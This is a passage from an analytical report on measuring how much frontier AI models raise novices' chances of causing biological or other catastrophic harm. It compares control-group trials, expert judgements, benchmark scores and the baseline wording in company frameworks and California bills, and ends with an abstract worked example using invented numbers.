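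Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

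Whether partial progress counts as uplift depends on the threshold's wording. OpenAI's threshold requires help that "enables" novices to create a known threat, so getting further before failing is not enough. Anthropic's threshold uses the phrase "significantly help", so an assessor could reasonably give partial progress some weight, since a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

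The trial also measured the effect of AI in general, because people could switch freely between three companies' models and the researchers added new ones as the companies released them. This design fits a clause that excludes all AI from the baseline, such as the current versions of "net new". It doesn't measure how much any one model adds beyond what its rivals already provide, so a company could not use the results to support a claim about marginal risk.

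The models made a much larger difference when people worked only on a computer. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, described a trial in which novices answered difficult biology questions with either internet search or several leading models. Those with the models consistently did better than the search group, with about four times the accuracy, and they also beat trained experts on several sets of questions. Both this trial and the laboratory trial compared AI with the internet alone, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A company that wants to know whether novices can make something should give more weight to the laboratory result, even though it is less precise.

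### How well the control group fits the 2021 clause

The laboratory trial is the best public evidence on what novices can do without AI, although no company designed it to test its own threshold. The table compares the trial's control group with the person described in OpenAI's 2021 clause.

| | OpenAI's clause | Control group of Hong and colleagues | Likely effect on p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Tools available in 2021 | The internet of summer 2025, with AI tools blocked | Too high |
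| Access | Unlimited | Search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos, but no messaging or posting | Too low |
| Time | No deadline | 39 sessions of four hours | Too low |
| Laboratory | Not specified | Fully equipped, with materials in stock | Too high, if the clause does not assume a laboratory |

The control group could read discussion forums but not post questions. A novice in 2021 could have described a failed experiment on a public forum and perhaps received an answer from a professional. OpenAI's baseline covers tools, which arguably include forums, even though people write the answers. The ban was reasonable because a stranger might paste in a chatbot's reply, but it made the control group weaker than the clause implies.

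The sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Most participants did not finish the core tasks in that time, and with a year the completion rates might have been several times higher in both groups. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a model helps someone obtain them.

These errors work in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the control group was too strong or too weak overall. The date is probably the least important error for the core tasks, because the methods are well established and most of the useful explanations were online before 2022. It would matter more for a technique that researchers had recently simplified.

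Researchers could approximate the web of 2021 by limiting searches to pages from before 2022 or by using archived copies. However, archives miss many videos and databases, and websites often change a page without changing its date. Participants would also remember what they had learned since 2021, including from chatbots. A third group with this restricted access would still be worth trying, because the gap between the two control groups would show how much the choice of year matters.

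Most trials compare access to a model with access to today's internet without AI. The closest match is the "non-LLM baseline" in Anthropic's first policy, which the company has since dropped. OpenAI's 2021 clause and Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons use slightly different baselines.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

Search engines now include AI summaries, so Hong and colleagues had to block these as well as chatbot websites, on both the participants' devices and the laboratory's network. Anthropic doesn't mention in its description of the Opus 4 trial whether the "basic internet resources" included AI summaries.

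Participants can also break the rules. The laboratory trial banned them from studying the tasks at home, but no one checked what they did in the evenings during the eight weeks. At the end, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI for help.

This kind of contamination makes a model look less useful than it is. If a fraction c of the control group secretly uses equally good AI throughout, the control group's success rate rises from p0 to p0 + c(p1 − p0), where p1 is the AI group's success rate, and the measured uplift falls to (1 − c)(p1 − p0). If one in five people in the control group cheats, a true uplift of ten percentage points would appear as eight.

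The four people who admitted using AI did so in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If their benefit was proportional to their use, they reduced the measured uplift by little more than 1%. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but a great many would have had to do so to hide a large effect.

Contamination is a bigger problem in a small trial, because one dishonest participant can change the result. Suppose the control group in Anthropic's planning trial had ten people, and one of them secretly used a chatbot as good as Opus 4 and scored 63%. For the group to average 25%, the other nine must have averaged about 21%. Excluding the cheat would raise the ratio from 2.5 to 3.0, above Anthropic's limit of 2.8. There is no evidence that this happened.

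The group with the model can have the opposite problem if people hardly use it. In the laboratory trial, some participants barely used the AI models, and 40% never uploaded an image to one. This puts the estimate of p1 below the value for an attacker who would use the model all day. However, the heaviest users did no better in cell culture than the others, so more use might not have helped much.

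### Small trials in 2026

Anthropic's more recent trials have mostly been small. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Six people, the control group, had only the internet, while ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical errors and were significantly better than the control group's.

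Anthropic used this trial to study known biological weapons, but its threshold for those weapons is about people with basic technical backgrounds. Biologists with doctorates have a higher p0, which leaves less for the model to add. They also have a higher p1, because they are better at asking questions and noticing mistakes. The uplift for novices could therefore be larger or smaller than the uplift measured in the trial.

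The trial had a control group, but Anthropic defined a notable result by a fixed score, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors among people using the model. In the earlier symbols, this is a limit on p1 alone. A model that reduced the average from two errors in the control group to 1.7 would have met the threshold while adding very little, whereas one that reduced it from 17 to four would have missed it despite a huge improvement.

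Comparisons between models in small trials are also unreliable. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, while people using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made 5.6. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this work. The earlier group had four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, a few unusually good or bad protocols can change the average.

Anthropic used an even smaller control group in June 2026, in a trial of Claude Mythos 5 on novel chemical weapons. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model gave significant uplift over the control group. But with only three people in that group, one unusually weak chemist would account for a third of the evidence about p0.

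Government laboratories have also found these trials hard to run at scale. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) reports a trial with ten inexperienced employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The control group had only the internet, and the results showed some sign of a benefit from AI but no statistically significant one. The paper notes that such studies can take months to plan and run, and that companies may have released a better model by then.

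### Experts' judgements in place of a control group

Some of Anthropic's "uplift trials" have no control group. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists the model and asked them to devise catastrophic scenarios, then had outside experts judge how much the model had helped. For Mythos 5, it repeated the exercise with five teams of three. Such studies estimate what people can do with a model, but the graders have to imagine what the same people would have done without it.

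Anthropic also asks experts to try out its models and rate the uplift from zero to four. Zero means nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search", three is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and four to consulting a world-leading expert. The zero rating is based on the same comparison as Anthropic's first policy, with search engines and textbooks, but the experts don't have to run any searches. They judge from experience what a simple web search would have found.

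Such judgements can differ widely. Anthropic reported that, of three chemistry experts who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero, meaning it was no better than a simple search. The experts may have tried different scenarios or asked different questions.

The laboratory trial gives a rare chance to check experts' estimates of p0 against a measured result. Before it ended, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues found that 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the group with models did. The predicted rate for novices without AI was almost twice the measured rate, and the large uplift the forecasters expected did not appear.

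Trial participants are not much better at guessing how they would have done in the other group. Over the eight weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it did. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's finding that seven of nine participants in a crop disease exercise thought the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1.

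In an earlier version of that exercise, Anthropic replaced part of the control group with a more useful comparison. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can take the place of a world-leading specialist. To test this on a harmless problem, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to three teams with general biologists and three with plant-disease specialists. Two of the general teams did better than all three specialist teams.

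The threshold implies a comparison between general biologists using Mythos 5 and specialists using the AI of 2023, but in this exercise both kinds of team had Mythos 5. This makes the result more striking, because specialists should do at least as well with the model as without it. However, there were only three teams on each side, and the specialist teams came out slightly ahead when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1. Graders also estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team tried to do the work that way.

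Anthropic reported no control group limited to the internet for Mythos 5.1. It now says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. Those failures are reasonable evidence that the model can't yet replace the best specialists, since an expert can recognise bad advice without a control group, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the model helps people with less expertise.

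### Fixed scores, and what Meta and OpenAI do

Automated tests are cheaper still. Developers often compare a model's score on a set of questions with the average score of human experts, or with a threshold chosen beforehand. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%.

Comparing a model's test score with an expert's changes the baseline in a clause about novices. The clause concerns what a novice can do without the model, whereas the test shows whether the model outscores a specialist. A novice using a model that does so has something like a specialist to consult, which should help a great deal, but the novice must still ask the right questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on such tests, yet found little benefit in the laboratory. They suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise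 wrong answers, and that tests written by experts in technical language can be a misleading guide to how useful a model is to a beginner.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer basic questions even when testers use it skilfully, it is unlikely to help a novice much, whatever the baseline.

OpenAI relies on this kind of test to apply its 2021 clause. Before release, it runs automated evaluations as proxies for the risk and compares the results with performance levels it has set in advance. It accepts that some of these tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't establish that it has crossed one. It then considers other evidence, such as testing by experts and outside organisations. The process, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't require a group of people limited to the tools of 2021, so the year can affect the result only when someone sets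 the performance levels or weighs the evidence.

Like a fixed baseline year, a fixed score has the advantage that it doesn't change when search engines improve. A company with a present-day baseline would have to keep raising the score as more of the answers became easy to find. If it didn't, it would in effect be using the baseline from the year it set the score, whatever its policy said.

Meta uses both substitutes. In cybersecurity, after the simple hacking puzzles, a model can be rated High by producing a working attack on a serious flaw in widely used software. Meta also compares results with human experts, a sensible substitute for the missing baseline because an attacker without the model would have to hire them. But a model passes the test whether it finds a flaw in an hour or after a month of expensive computing. To show the saving of money or time that its scenarios require, Meta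 would also have to record how long the experts took and what they would charge.

For fraud, Meta asks experts to study current scams, identify the criminals' biggest bottlenecks and judge whether AI could remove them. But criminals already use AI, so current scams reflect some of its effects. Writing convincing messages in many languages, for example, would have been a serious bottleneck without frontier AI, but if chatbots have already solved that problem, the experts will not identify it as one. The method therefore tends to replace the no-AI baseline in Meta's scenario with a present-day one.

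In biology, Meta compares a model with the level of performance it believes would remove an existing bottleneck, such as expert-level performance. This assumes that the bottleneck is a lack of expertise. If attackers instead lack manual skill or access to materials, a model can match experts and still give attackers little help. Meta can follow a high score with an uplift study or more testing by experts, which could show whether the model would help attackers.

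Starting with cheap tests and running trials only on models that score well is a sensible use of money. It is also cautious, provided that the company treats a high score as a reason for stronger safeguards until it has better evidence. But a high score can't support the conclusion that a model is acceptable because it adds little to what people already have. To make that argument, a company has to measure what people can do without the model.

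## One model judged under different clauses: a worked example

This example applies six of these clauses to one model, using invented numbers. The harmful task is abstract and does not represent any real weapon or method.

The task is one essential part of preparing an attack. A novice works on it for up to three years and either completes it or fails. A company has just built a general-purpose model that would help. Training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million, so SB 53 would cover the model, as SB 1047 would have. The table gives typical costs and times for novices who succeed.

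| What the novice has | Chance of success | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and a search engine that returns only links | 0.2% | $200,000 | 30 months |
| Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | 0.4% | $180,000 | 28 months |
| The AI models of 2023 and today's other tools | 0.5% | $160,000 | 24 months |
| Today's freely available AI | 1% | $120,000 | 18 months |
| The new model | 25% | $40,000 | 6 months |

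The two Californian carve-outs don't depend on these probabilities, so the example also needs a model output. Most of the model's help is in a ten-page guide it writes for the novice. Nine pages compile material from open journals, and the tenth corrects a mistake that ruins nearly every attempt. At the start of the example, nobody has published the correction and no other AI model gives it. The few novices who succeed without the new model find the correction by trial and error.

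### The verdicts at the start

Most company clauses require a "significant" or "meaningful" gap without giving a number, so suppose every assessor uses five percentage points as the threshold. Suppose also that the guide meets the other conditions in both Californian definitions, such as the minimum number of deaths. In the table, "counts" means that the help meets the company's standard or stays within the legal definition.

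| Clause | Verdict | The word that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | Counts | "Search engines" sets p0 at 0.2%, so the uplift is 24.8 points. |
| Tools of 2021 | Counts | "2021" sets p0 at 0.4%, so the uplift is 24.6 points. |
| "Uniquely enable" (2025 definition) | Counts | "Uniquely" requires near-certain failure without this model, and 99 in 100 novices fail with today's free AI. |
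| "Substantially contribute" (2026 definition) | Counts | "Material" describes the guide's part in the novice's success well. |
| SB 1047's carve-out | Counts | "Accessible" rules out the exclusion, because an ordinary person can't get the correction anywhere else. |
| SB 53's carve-out | Counts | "Publicly" rules out the exclusion, because nobody has made the correction public. |

All six clauses give the same result because the new model is far ahead of everything else. The verdict on "uniquely enable" is the least secure, because the assessor has to treat a 1% chance of success as none and a 25% chance as enough to say the model made the attack possible. Since three in four novices still fail, a stricter assessor could conclude that the model gives significant uplift without enabling anything. Meta set no figure for either judgement. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, it said that evaluation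 science was not yet robust enough to give definitive numbers for uplift, and left the decision to experts and senior managers.

### Changing one thing at a time

The clauses start to disagree once the same help is available elsewhere, or once the user hardly needs it. Consider three separate changes to the example:

- A rival releases an open model that writes the same guide. Anyone can use it free of charge, and a novice who does so succeeds 24% of the time. The rival trained it from scratch for $60 million.
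- A scientist publishes the whole guide, including the correction, on a popular website. A novice with textbooks and a search engine now succeeds 21% of the time.
- The user is an expert, who succeeds 85% of the time without the model and 88% of the time with it. The model cuts the work from twelve months to eight.

| Clause | Rival's open model | Published guide | Expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
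| Search engines and textbooks | Counts | Does not count | Does not count, unless the time saved is enough |
| Tools of 2021 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| "Uniquely enable" | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| "Substantially contribute" | Counts | Disputed | Disputed |
| SB 1047's carve-out | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| SB 53's carve-out | Counts | Does not count | Counts |

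The rival's release reverses the verdict on "uniquely enable", since a novice could now succeed without this model. It also reverses the verdict under SB 1047, but only because the rival's model cost too little to be a "covered model". If the rival had spent $160 million and used enough computing power, the guide would still have counted under SB 1047. The developer's legal position would therefore have depended on its rival's training budget. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) avoids this by ruling out every foundation model as an alternative source.

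The release does not change the result for search engines as long as they return only links. If a search company used the rival's model to write answers, the new model's uplift would fall to one point.

Publishing the guide lowers the uplift over textbooks and search to four points, just below the limit, and both carve-outs now exclude the guide. The help still clearly counts only under the 2021 clause, where the uplift remains 24.6 points because the website did not exist in 2021. That result is hard to defend if the only concern is what the model adds, since a novice who was refused would turn to a page that anyone can find.

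The form of publication also matters. Suppose the scientist publishes only the correction, in a specialist archive, and the novice's chance with textbooks and search rises to just 3%. The uplift is then 22 points, so the help counts again under the first clause. It probably counts under SB 1047 too, because an ordinary person would not reasonably come across the archive. Under SB 53, the correction itself is public, but the guide probably still counts because nobody has published anything substantially similar to it.

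With an expert user, the uplift is only three points. The 2021 clause covers only novices, so help to this person falls outside it however large the uplift. Anthropic's 2023 wording also included lower costs, so the four months saved could count if they substantially increased the risk. The carve-outs give the same result because they depend on what the guide contains and where else it is available. SB 1047's standard is still an "ordinary person", even when the real reader is a specialist. These results would not justify lowering the model's overall rating, since novices could use it too.

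The verdict on "substantially contribute" is disputed in the last two cases because the guide provides much of the help but hardly changes the outcome. An assessor who applied the no-AI baseline from Meta's "net new" test would count neither case.

### Ratio and difference

The five-point limit measures uplift as a difference, p1 − p0. A company could instead use the ratio p1/p0 and say the model makes success 25 times as likely as today's free AI does. The ratio is much more sensitive to the choice of baseline when p0 is small.

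| Baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and search | 24.8 points | 125 |
| Tools of 2021 | 24.6 points | 62.5 |
| AI models of 2023 | 24.5 points | 50 |
| Today's free AI | 24 points | 25 |

The ratio changes fivefold from the top row to the bottom, while the difference changes by less than one point. Small values of p0 are also very hard to measure. If the true chance is 0.4%, a control group of 76 people, as in the 2025 laboratory trial near Boston, will contain no successes about three times in four. Calculating the ratio would then require dividing by zero, but the researchers could still estimate the difference at roughly 25 points.

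Ratios and differences can also rank the same risks in opposite orders. Suppose the new model raises a trained technician's chance of success from 40% to 70%. The technician gains 30 percentage points and the novice only 24, but the novice gains far more by ratio, because the model multiplies the novice's chance by 25 and the technician's by 1.75. Anthropic once used a limit of 2.8 for the ratio between two groups' scores on written plans. If the same limit were applied to success rates, the technician's increase would fall below it, even though the model turns failure into success for three technicians in every ten.

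A ratio can also make a small increase in risk look large. Today's free AI makes a novice five times as likely to succeed as textbooks and search do, well above a limit of 2.8, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a simpler example: a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths. The paper concludes that companies should state an increase in risk as an amount, not as a proportion.

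### How many people try

Neither measure includes the number of attempts. Suppose ten novices and two technicians each attempt the task once over a decade. The new model raises the expected number of successes by 2.4 among the novices (10 × 0.24) and by 0.6 among the technicians (2 × 0.30). The novices therefore account for more of the added danger, although the model helps each technician more.

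A small difference per person can matter a great deal if enough people are involved. If 500 novices used today's free AI instead of textbooks and search, the 0.8-point difference would add four expected successes, more than the new model adds when ten novices use it. A company that looked only at uplift per person would call the free AI harmless and the new model dangerous.

The model may also increase the number of people who try, because it cuts the cost from $120,000 to $40,000 and the time from eighteen months to six. Suppose thirty novices make the attempt instead of ten. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 (10 × 0.01) without the model to 7.5 (30 × 0.25) with it, an increase of 7.4. Multiplying the uplift of 0.24 by the original ten attempts gives only 2.4, about a third of the true increase. An uplift trial can't measure the part that comes from additional attempts, because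 the researchers decide how many people take part.

The number of attempts also affects whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A single novice using today's free AI will almost certainly fail, but if a hundred novices try independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. It is then no longer reasonable to say that the attack would not occur without the new model, even though each novice's chance of success is the same as before.

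### Stating the risk added above a baseline

IAPS argues that companies should set thresholds in terms of absolute risk above a baseline, meaning the amount by which the risk has changed. A relative threshold is instead a proportion of the baseline. GovAI uses "absolute risk" differently, to mean the total amount of risk, and calls any difference from a baseline "marginal risk". An absolute threshold in IAPS's sense is therefore a limit on marginal risk in GovAI's terms.

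IAPS criticised Anthropic's tentative 2023 definition of the safety level above ASL-3. A model could reach that level if AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI had to equal the risk from everything else. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the company acted. If better defences lowered the non-AI risk, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous. Published estimates of the non-AI risk also vary, so a company could choose whichever one suited it.

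IAPS looked to other industries for numbers. It cites a survey in which the highest yearly risk regulators would tolerate of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion. IAPS tentatively suggests that AI companies choose their upper threshold from this range and set the next threshold down a hundred times lower. Both thresholds would apply to a model's risk before safeguards.

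Suppose one novice a year attempts the task, and one in a thousand completed tasks leads to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The model raises the novice's chance of success by about 25 percentage points over a non-AI baseline. The added risk is 1 × 0.25 × 0.001, or about one in 4,000 a year, which exceeds every limit in the survey.

Stating the risk this way solves the problem of ratios, but the company still has to choose a baseline. If the baseline includes the rival's open model, the uplift is one point and the added risk is one in 100,000 a year. With thresholds at one in 10,000 and one in a million, the same model drops from above the upper threshold to between the two. IAPS's example of a threshold also contains a necessity test, since it describes a catastrophe caused by AI as one that "would not have been possible on the non-AI baseline". Read literally, this would exclude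 every attack in the worked example, because a novice had some chance of success even without AI. The wording "would not have happened" would fit IAPS's argument better.

### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

The main objection is that nobody knows the numbers well enough. In the example, a trial could measure the 25 points fairly well, but the other two figures are guesses. If the number of attempts is between one a decade and ten a year, and the chance that a completed task leads to mass deaths is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the added risk is between one in 400,000 and one in 40 a year, a 10,000-fold range.

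Koessler and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against basing decisions directly on risk estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A company can exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one partial remedy, having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one person can easily steer the final figure.

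*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It also describes a more careful method that researchers have applied to nine models of cybersecurity risk. They divide an attack into steps, estimate each step without AI, use test results to estimate how much AI changes it, and combine the estimates. This shows which step contributes most to the uncertainty, but it can't supply missing data.

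Covering every possible attack in this way would be extremely difficult, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a small number of scenarios. A company that does so should not allot the whole tolerable risk to each scenario. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, for which regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards. If the task in the worked example were one of ten equally serious dangers, its share of a one-in-10,000 limit would be one in 100,000.

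IAPS accepts that very low probabilities are hard to measure and suggests using qualitative thresholds as well. Rough estimates are still enough for some decisions. Even the lowest estimate in the example, one in 400,000 a year, is above a lower threshold of one in a million, so the company would need some extra protection whichever estimate was right. But the company couldn't tell from the same estimates whether the model had crossed the upper threshold of one in 10,000.

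Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which a company can test more reliably. With one attempt a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths, a limit of one in 10,000 a year allows an uplift of ten points, or five points if there are two attempts a year. The company could publish the permitted uplift with its baseline and assumptions, and outsiders could challenge each separately. If a government had evidence that ten people a year were trying, the permitted uplift would fall to one point, and the new model would reach the threshold even with the rival's open model in the baseline.
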